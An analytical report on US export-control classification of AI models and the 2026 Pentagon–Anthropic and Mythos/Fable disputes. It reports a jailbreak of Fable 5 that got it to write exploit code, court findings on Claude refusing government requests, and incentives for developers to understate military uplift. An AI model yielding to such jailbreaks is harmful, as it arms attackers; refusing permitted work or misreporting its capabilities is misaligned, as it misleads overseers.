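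The test for "specially designed" has two steps, which lawyers call catch and release. The first step catches an item if development gave it the properties responsible for a performance level that the list controls. It also catches parts, accessories and software for use with a listed item. In the second step, an item that meets any one of the releases is no longer considered specially designed (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Under ITAR, the releases cover ordinary fasteners such as screws, and items equivalent to something already in production for unlisted products. They also cover items developed for both listed and unlisted products, or for general use with no particular product in mind. To use either of these last two releases, the exporter needs proof in documents from the time of development. For example, a cooling fan for a military radar is specially designed unless the maker's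 files show that it also developed the fan for hospital scanners.

If the item is not on the Munitions List, the exporter turns to the EAR's Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, each with separate groups for equipment, materials, software and technology. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774* sets out the order of review. The exporter first checks the "600 series" and some spacecraft entries, which take priority over the rest of the list. The 600 series consists mostly of less sensitive military items that used to be on the Munitions List. The exporter then checks the catch-all entries for the 600 series and spacecraft, applying a similar catch-and-release test, and finally the ordinary entries. An item that matches nothing gets the label EAR99.

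EAR99 items usually need no licence, but the exporter still has to check the destination, the customer and the intended use. A laptop that can normally be shipped to Norway without a licence may need one if the buyer is on a government blacklist or works on missiles.

Officials see very few of these decisions before the goods leave. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, American companies exported $8.5 billion of items under a BIS licence that year, or 0.4% of all US exports. Another 0.9% left under a licence exception, a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. For most of the rest, the exporter alone had decided that no Commerce licence was needed.

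### What an unsure exporter can do

An exporter that doesn't know whether an item belongs on the Munitions List can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination. The department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and considers the item's form, its function and performance, and the history of its design and use. Under eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, the exporter gets a preliminary response within 10 working days, can ask for faster treatment if there is no ruling after 45 days, and can appeal. State Department officials estimate in the *Request for Commodity Jurisdiction Determination Form* (2026) that they will receive about 300 requests a year and that each form takes four hours to complete. The notice *New DDTC AES Data Element and Response Message* adds that an exporter may apply for an export licence while it waits.

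If the exporter is sure that the EAR apply but unsure which entry covers the item, it can ask BIS to classify the item. BIS closed 3,700 such requests in fiscal year 2023 and took 201 days on average, which is long enough for an AI developer to release a model's successor.

Both procedures have long been slow. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that BIS had met its 14-day limit for only 13% of classification requests, with a median of 39 days. The State Department exceeded its 95-day maximum in 62% of jurisdiction cases. One company said it had missed a significant contract in China because it waited more than a year for a ruling, which went in its favour. Officials at two other companies said they were reluctant to ask again. Delays thus leave more decisions to exporters, including those unsure enough to want help.

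### What disciplines the exporter

Civil liability for exporting a listed item without a licence does not depend on intent, so a company can owe a penalty for an honest misreading of the list. Knowledge matters more at the last step, when the exporter checks the customer and the purpose. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer this if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so a sales team with an order from a drone factory can't protect itself by not asking what the factory makes.

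Exporters generally must keep records for five years. Records of exports under an ITAR exemption must describe the item and give the customer, the stated use, the date and the name of the person responsible, so an official who doubts a classification can find out who made it.

The State Department strongly encourages companies to report their own violations. BIS has gone further since 2023 by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as a reason for a heavier penalty.

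According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, the bureau completed 53 administrative cases that year, imposed $108 million in civil penalties, and sent 455 warning letters. One case, against the software company Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the penalties, so the other 52 averaged about $250,000. A large AI developer could treat a typical penalty as a business expense, but not the biggest ones, which include $300 million for Seagate in 2023 and $252 million for Applied Materials in 2026. Cadence, Seagate, and Applied Materials had each supplied a restricted customer, which is easier to prove than an engineer's misreading of a technical entry.

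Officials can also override an exporter's classification. The State Department can rule that an item belongs on the Munitions List, and BIS can send a company an is-informed letter that requires a licence for exports the lists would otherwise allow. Officials do much of their checking after the fact. In fiscal year 2023, BIS made 3,411 formal findings on whether a particular export needed a licence, all for investigators at its own enforcement office, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

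### Encryption as a precedent

Encryption is the closest software precedent for AI, because it is a general-purpose civilian technology that is also valuable to armies and spies. The United States treated strong commercial encryption as a munition until the end of 1996, when the Commerce Department took over its regulation. Companies then generally had to wait for a technical review before exporting. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced the 30-day wait for less sensitive products with self-classification and an annual report.

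License Exception ENC, the standing permission for encryption exports, now sorts products by sensitivity. A company may classify an ordinary product itself and export it immediately. For more sensitive products, such as some encryption chips and forensic tools, it must file a classification request. Once it files, it can ship to a group of friendly countries immediately and to most others after 30 days, even if the review is still pending, according to BIS's *License Exception ENC*. The same guidance also requires a request, and sales reports twice a year, for network infrastructure, non-public source code, and products customised for governments.

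The annual self-classification reports go to BIS and to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. The intelligence agency gets a regularly updated list of products without having to approve each one. The entries are short, and product names are limited to 50 characters, so officials can learn that a product exists but have little basis for checking its classification. The state also collects less now that encryption is common. Since March 2021, most mass-market products have needed no annual report, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Reminder*.

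Two parts of this arrangement would suit AI well. Scrutiny rises with sensitivity, and an agency can't delay a product indefinitely by failing to respond. But encryption is much easier to classify than AI. The engineers chose the algorithm and key length, so they can work out most of the classification from their own design, without estimating how much the product would help a foreign army.

### What audits and settlements have found

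The 2002 audit, the most detailed public check of official classifications, found errors by the government itself. BIS completed 12,457 classification requests from 1998 to 2001 but referred only 40 to the State and Defense Departments. Twelve of these turned out to be State Department items, 18 needed a full jurisdiction review, and only nine clearly belonged to Commerce. The auditors found at least 253 more requests that seemed to meet the criteria for referral, and several items that BIS had wrongly told companies were under Commerce's jurisdiction. Commerce rejected these findings and said it had not misclassified any items.

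In one case, BIS classified explosive detectors so that their maker could ship them to most countries without a licence. A competitor that sold the same devices under State Department licences complained, and the State Department ruled that the devices fell under its own rules. The government might not have noticed the mistake without that complaint. About two-thirds of the classifications in those years were for items that generally needed no licence to most destinations, so there would have been no later licence application to reveal a mistake.

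When the Defense and Commerce departments both advised the State Department on jurisdiction over an item, they disagreed 35% of the time. These were doubtful cases, since companies had asked for help with them, but a new AI model would be doubtful too. GAO later warned in testimony that unclear jurisdiction lets exporters, rather than the government, decide which restrictions apply.

The largest recent case of exporter error involved the defence company RTX, formerly Raytheon Technologies. In August 2024, RTX agreed to a $200 million settlement over 750 alleged ITAR violations between 2017 and 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations*. RTX neither admitted nor denied the allegations. According to its *Form 8-K* (2024), most of its disclosures resulted from old classification errors at companies it had acquired or merged with.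 The government suspended half the penalty on condition that RTX spend the money on compliance, and required an outside compliance officer and an audit.

Radical Compliance's *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess* (2024) traces many of the errors to Rockwell Collins, an aerospace company that had wrongly classified some defence articles under the less strict EAR. It sent technical information about fighter jet components to Chinese suppliers who were not allowed to see it. United Technologies, which bought Rockwell Collins in 2018 and later became part of RTX, had received a State Department letter in 2012 about its own failures to establish which rules covered its products. Raytheon made mistakes because it gave too little guidance to the hardware engineers who classified its products.

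These were experienced arms exporters with compliance departments and every reason to know the Munitions List. Software companies would start with less experience and vaguer criteria. Still, the system eventually worked to some extent. According to the State Department (2024), RTX voluntarily disclosed every alleged violation, and it paid penalties for many of them long after they happened.

### Errors that leave no record

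Enforcement statistics include only the errors that someone noticed. BIS's civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but the increase reflects the bureau's priorities and one case more than how carefully exporters classified their products. Many of the known violations were reported by the companies themselves. For example, the State Department based the ITAR violations in its charging letter to Boeing on 24 voluntary disclosures.

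A wrong classification can also leave an exporter without the records that would reveal the mistake. RTX lacked complete records for some violations because it had believed that the EAR applied and so had not kept the records that ITAR requires. In its charging letter, quoted by Radical Compliance, the State Department concedes that there may have been further undisclosed violations.

Official reviews are only a partial check on how exporters classify their products. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS conducted 79 compliance reviews covering 600-series items and similar products, and found no violation in 86% of them. If BIS had picked these cases at random, the true share with violations would probably lie between 8% and 23%. But BIS does not say in its report how it picked them, and a violation could be a paperwork error rather than a wrong classification.

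Independent double checks would give a better estimate of the number of wrong classifications. Suppose a company's auditors find 40 errors in a set of files, official auditors find 30 in the same set, and 12 appear on both lists. The officials found 12 of the company's 40, or 30%. If they were equally likely to spot any other error, their 30 are about 30% of the total, which is therefore about 100. The two teams together found 58, so both missed about 42. This method underestimates the total if both teams misread the rules in the same way.

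### A general-purpose model goes through the steps

Suppose the Californian company whose model helps a foreign brigade plan attacks tries to classify that model. The model's generality probably keeps it off the Munitions List. The list has no entry for general-purpose language models, and a catch-all probably doesn't apply either, because the company developed the model with no particular military product in mind, which is one of the grounds for release from the catch-all.

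The State Department could still add an unlisted product to its control list. ITAR lets officials designate an item that performs as well as something on the list, and requires them to control an item in future if it provides a "critical military or intelligence advantage". Under BIS's *Part 774*, Commerce has a similar power over unlisted items that provide at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States. These clauses come closer to measuring military uplift than anything else in the procedure. But officials have to invoke them, and a company that sees no entry for its product has little reason to ask them to. When the State Department considers whether an advantage is critical, it looks at the item's performance and at how other countries control such items, but it does not have to compare what a user could achieve with and without the item.

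On the Commerce list, the only entry for the weights of advanced models came with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the department doesn't enforce. The company would probably end up with EAR99, or with a mild encryption classification if the product contains encryption. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it may not even get that far, because the EAR generally do not cover published software. The release that is hardest to reverse therefore gets the least review. (Whether a foreigner's use of a model on an American server is an export at all is a separate dispute.)

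Classification is also harder when a product's abilities aren't planned in advance. A missile's maker knows its planned range before the first test flight and can compare that figure with the list, but a language model's developer has no planned hit rate for drone strikes to compare. The release for general-use products also depends on what the developer had in mind during development, so an unexpected ability may not change the classification.

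A company may have to classify each fine-tuned version of its model separately. If it adapts the model for a navy's targeting system, it has developed that version for a particular military product, and the version may no longer qualify for the general-use release. Classification is harder if the company trains the model on secret drawings of a listed weapon. Controlled information stays under ITAR after somebody builds it into another product, but ITAR has no test for whether a model's weights still contain a drawing. Customers can also fine-tune a model, sometimes without the developer's knowledge.

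Defence contracts could settle some of these cases easily. The current Munitions List in the eCFR has an entry for certain weapons still in development. The entry doesn't apply if the Pentagon's contract identifies them as having both civil and military applications. A contract for an adapted model could likewise state which rules cover it, while the people who understand the project are still involved.

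A model's answers may need their own classification. ITAR's definition of "technical data" includes information required to design, build, operate or repair a defence article, and software directly related to one. It excludes general scientific principles and published information. An answer that combines published facts into a working missile guidance design is hard to classify, because the design itself is not public.

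ITAR counts the military training of foreign forces, including "military advice", as a defence service. A retired American colonel who helped a foreign brigade plan its attacks would probably need the State Department's permission. The definition doesn't mention automated advice, so it is unclear whether a company provides a defence service when its model gives the same help. A company can't wait months for a ruling on each answer, so it has to decide in advance which kinds of request the model should refuse, and it will sometimes be wrong.

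### A shared scheme for military uplift

A scheme for AI could keep the division of labour in export law but replace the list entries with tests. Congress would give an agency the power to publish a small set of military tasks, a public baseline for each, and the level of uplift that triggers closer review, such as a 50% cut in planning time. The developer would run the tests, put the model in one of three groups and file a report. The groups could follow those for encryption:

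| Group | What the developer does | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift below the level | Reports a summary and releases the model | Audits a random sample of reports |
| Uplift above the level, on the developer's own servers | Reports full results and waits 30 days | Compares them with the classified baseline; if it does not respond, the release can go ahead |
| Uplift above the level, with published weights or a version adapted for a foreign force | Reports full results and waits for a decision | Must decide by a fixed date |

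Officials could move a model to another group if the classified baseline changed the result. This correction should carry no penalty, because the developer could not have seen the baseline. The developer would have to test again after major new training, before adapting the model for a military customer, or when real misuse revealed an ability that the tests had missed.

Both sides would keep records for at least five years. The developer would record the exact version of the model, the instructions and software that the testers used, the results, and the person who chose the group. The state would record the baseline it applied, its decision, and the name of the official responsible, in a form that the congressional intelligence committees could read. If a model later proved more dangerous than expected, investigators could use these records to determine whether the test or the baseline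 was at fault.

Random audits would also let officials estimate how often developers misclassify their models. Export control has never had an error rate for self-classification as a whole. Suppose developers put 30 models in the lowest group in a year and misclassify six of them. If officials retest six of the 30 at random, they have a 77% chance of finding at least one error. On average they would find only about one of the six, but they could estimate how many they had missed. That estimate would be fairly good after a few years of audits.

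### Objections to the scheme

A developer gains from finding little uplift because models in the lowest group can be released without a wait. Suppose a wrong classification lets a company release a model a month earlier and earn an extra $10 million. If officials catch one error in five, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable. If they catch one in twenty, it has to exceed $200 million, the size of the RTX settlement. Most export penalties are far smaller, so the scheme would need frequent audits, unusually large fines, or both.

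The knowledge standard offers less protection against untested model capabilities than against suspicious customers. The law treats a company that ignores an obvious warning sign as having knowledge, but a company that never tested its model for battle planning may really not know how good the model is at it. To close this gap, the law would have to require the tests and penalise developers for skipping them, whatever the results would have been.

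BIS may not have the staff to correct exporters' mistakes. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has lost about 20% of its staff, that licence applications have piled up, and that the average wait rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. BIS replies in its annual report that 62 days is well within the 90-day legal benchmark and close to the 60 days of 2024. The 2024 figure suggests that most of the slowdown came before the staff losses of 2025. BIS was still slower in 2025 than in 2023, even though it handled about a fifth fewer applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) had already recommended better workforce planning.

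The 30-day default protects developers from such delays but puts the public at risk, since a model can go ahead because nobody had time to review it. That is tolerable for a model on the company's own servers but would be reckless for published weights, so the third group has to wait for a decision. Only a few companies build the most capable models, which reduces the officials' workload a little. But there could easily be hundreds of adapted versions, so officials would probably have to let developers report similar ones together.

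Hiring more staff would not make officials agree. Specialists who contradicted each other on a third of doubtful cases would probably disagree at least as often about an AI model, which has no physical form and thousands of uses. Judging models by fixed tasks and a numerical threshold would reduce these disagreements, but only by moving them to the earlier stage when the agency chooses the tasks.

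Developers would also have good reason to fear arbitrary corrections. ITAR decisions are exempt from the ordinary law that lets courts review agency actions, and a company that disputes a jurisdiction ruling appeals to more senior officials in the same department. Export law generally keeps information from licence applications out of public view. If the scheme copied these features, an official could hold back a favoured company's competitor and outsiders would struggle to notice. Letting developers appeal to a security-cleared panel outside the deciding agency would be a reasonable safeguard.

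Finally, the scheme would not bind foreign developers. Delaying an American model by a month would achieve little if a free foreign model can do the same task nearly as well, as Kimi K3 did at locating people from their posts. Officials could therefore compare each result with that of the best freely available model and lift a restriction when such a model catches up.

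## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed restrictions on how the armed forces could use Claude, first in contract talks and then in two courts. No reporting scheme for military uplift existed at the time. Most of the undisputed facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August.

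### From negotiation to ultimatum

The Pentagon had good relations with Anthropic before the dispute. It had cleared the company to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

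In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked for a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a department-wide rule.

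In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Anthropic doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The reason it gave for its limit on surveillance was also partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

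On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

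Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

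### Whether Anthropic had a veto

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the Pentagon's systems. It could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a model after delivering it. At a hearing in May, an appeals judge asked why the company did not build the ban on autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said this was not currently possible, according to Courthouse News. A commander who ignored the ban would have broken a contract, possibly without Anthropic ever finding out.

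The Pentagon's best evidence for a veto came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the usage policy. But deciding on exceptions by telephone means judging individual operations, which Amodei had said Anthropic did not want to do. A commander can plan around a fixed ban more easily, although it allows less.

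Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show what worried the executive, and Michael did not cite any attempt to stop the operation. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei had told it that the company did not object to that use.

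### The supply-chain-risk designation

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Hegseth relied on Section 3252 of Title 10, a defence procurement statute from 2010, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Michael set out the government's rationale under the 2010 statute in a four-page memo he wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company insisted on terms stricter than the law and had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

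Under the Pentagon's own regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. An official who assesses a company while negotiating with it has a conflict of interest, much like a developer that tests its own product.

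The memo's main warning was also wrong. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company had no access to models on military systems. It argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws. That is technically possible, but the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so their only remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted.

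### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a commitment that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a further agreement to use the models.

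Both companies' terms therefore dealt with the same two dangers, but in different ways. Anthropic wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons even where the law allowed them. OpenAI's limit depends on what existing rules require, some of which the Pentagon writes. OpenAI said the contract held the department to the rules as they stood at signing, although the published wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether a later policy change would loosen the limit.

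OpenAI put more emphasis on technical control. It said it would run the models in the cloud instead of installing them on weapons, keep control of its own safety software, and involve security-cleared employees. These measures could give it a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had under its contract. Amodei, who had just lost the business to OpenAI, called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in early March. Outsiders cannot check how well the safeguards work on classified networks.

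### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The 2018 act lets an excluded company challenge its exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In San Francisco, where Lin heard the case, Anthropic challenged the 2010 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

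On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked these measures while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers by lawful means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. She based this partly on the timing. Anthropic had sold Claude under the same two limits for about two years without anyone in the government recording a supply chain concern. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the disagreement became public, and the government punished the company a day after Amodei's statement. The complaints about the press in Michael's memo also supported her finding.

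Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that the 2010 statute did not apply to the company. That law addresses the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system or secretly add harmful functions to it. She held that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

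Lin rejected one of Anthropic's broader claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. She also wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her ruling therefore let the Pentagon decide what the military needs, but not punish a supplier for publicly criticising those decisions.

### The appeals court's ruling

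The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI while the United States was fighting Iran.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the two judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 act. They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users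 asked. According to Defense News, Katsas called the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail "deeply sobering".

"It is the President and the Secretary of War who must" decide how to balance the competing risks, Katsas wrote for the majority. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. She had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

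### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement statute of 2010 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the court reviewed | A designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
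| Chance to respond | Too little, and too late | Prompt notice and a fair chance |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The statutes explain part of the disagreement. The 2018 act does not require an adversary, so the Pentagon did not have to portray Anthropic as an enemy to exclude it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had described in its own words the threats it had in mind.

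The courts also drew different conclusions about the government's motive. The timeline allows either conclusion, because Anthropic refused the clause and publicly explained why at almost the same time. Lin's view is more convincing for the wider measures, because a dispute over one military contract does not explain why agencies with no military role had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion, which the Pentagon could more easily defend as a response to the refusal itself.

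The judges also gave different weight to Claude's refusals of government requests. Lin gave little importance to its refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked with officials to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority took refusals of government requests as support for the Pentagon's fears.

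Like Anthropic, Katsas and Rao raised the unreliability of AI at the May hearing. Katsas said the government still had to worry that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called AI "a fundamental black box". Because competitors' models are also unpredictable, this is a poor reason to exclude only Anthropic, though it is a good reason to keep a model out of some military systems.

### Appeals and unfinished business

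The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, even when a contractor would supply it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its non-military business with defence contractors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.

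The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling may not be final either. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

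The outcome could also affect other suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A company that refuses a Pentagon term may now have to consider whether officials will use the refusal as evidence against it.

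The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, offers a more moderate version of the Pentagon's argument. Its lawyer Joel Thayer says a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). But Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms throughout, and the Pentagon wanted to change them. Thayer's objection would be strong against a supplier that added restrictions after the military had come to depend on it.

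### The cost of refusing and the ease of replacement

Anthropic could refuse, but it risked far more than one contract. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. Anthropic survived this partly because Lin blocked most of the measures within a month. A smaller developer that depended on government work might have had to give in before any court ruled.

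The Pentagon replaced Claude roughly on schedule. Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition, and in September the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's advanced cyber model. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun to use Mythos, and saw the talks as evidence that the government did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur.

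### What Congress did

Congress had passed both supply chain laws years before the dispute, and it did not decide whether the military may use AI for the two disputed purposes. Senate staff explained the 2010 law as a response to attacks on defence networks through a globalised technology industry. The law does not address what should happen when an American company refuses to let its model run autonomous weapons.

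That law gave Congress a small role. The defence secretary had to tell the relevant committees which less drastic measures he had considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out, and the committees did not ask for more. Lin held that the omission mattered because Congress might have responded differently if Hegseth had informed it properly. But even with the missing explanation, the committees would have been reviewing one company's exclusion rather than setting a rule for all suppliers.

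Rozenshtein filed a brief in support of Anthropic even though he thinks Congress should set the rules. The two positions are consistent because a court can stop an official from misusing an old law without giving the company the right to set military policy.

### The missing measurement

Neither side published a measurement of Claude's military uplift. Hegseth referred to "exquisite capabilities" without specifying a task or baseline. Anthropic said training and testing had shown that Claude was not ready for autonomous warfare, but it published no error rate that officials could compare with a human operator's.

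The Pentagon probably had better evidence. Before a new version of Claude goes into use, the department and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that resemble real military work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Published facts do not show whether anyone also compared staff with and without Claude, but the testers could have added that comparison, since they already had the model, realistic tasks and human answers.

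Anthropic's two limits did not depend on how much a model increased military capability. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said killed 156 people. He added that such a use would not have violated Anthropic's limits. Under those limits, an army could use a model to find and attack targets much faster as long as people still made the final decisions, but it could not use even a simple system that added little capability if that system chose its own targets.

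Testing might still have narrowed the disagreement over autonomous weapons. The two sides could have agreed on a test range, a set of tasks and an error rate that Claude had to meet before the Pentagon could use it without human control. Such a test would not have settled the argument about surveillance, because Anthropic objected to that use mainly on principle.

### A dispute with unusual hostility

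Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". In his leaked memo, Amodei told employees that the administration disliked the company because it favoured regulating AI and had not supported Trump. Trump's and Hegseth's attacks helped Anthropic in court by giving Judge Lin direct evidence of motive. If the Pentagon had quietly let the contract lapse and bought from OpenAI, Anthropic would have had few grounds to sue.

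In April, the D.C. Circuit cited the war with Iran as a reason not to intervene, and it might have been less reluctant in peacetime. The Pentagon also had several capable American suppliers to choose from, which few other defence ministries could count on. It is hard to know how often developers and armed forces privately settle disagreements about permitted uses, because such disputes rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

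## The US export order on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

In June 2026, while the Pentagon dispute was still in court, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models that were already in use. It required a licence before any foreign person could use them. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

### From release to withdrawal

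In April Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to 12 American companies under Project Glasswing, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The episode still damaged trust, and the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before the next models came out.

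On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

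Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy said other developers' models worried him too. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call the company got 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that the government then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable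 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models worldwide.

### What the testers found

In Amazon's test, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the faults.

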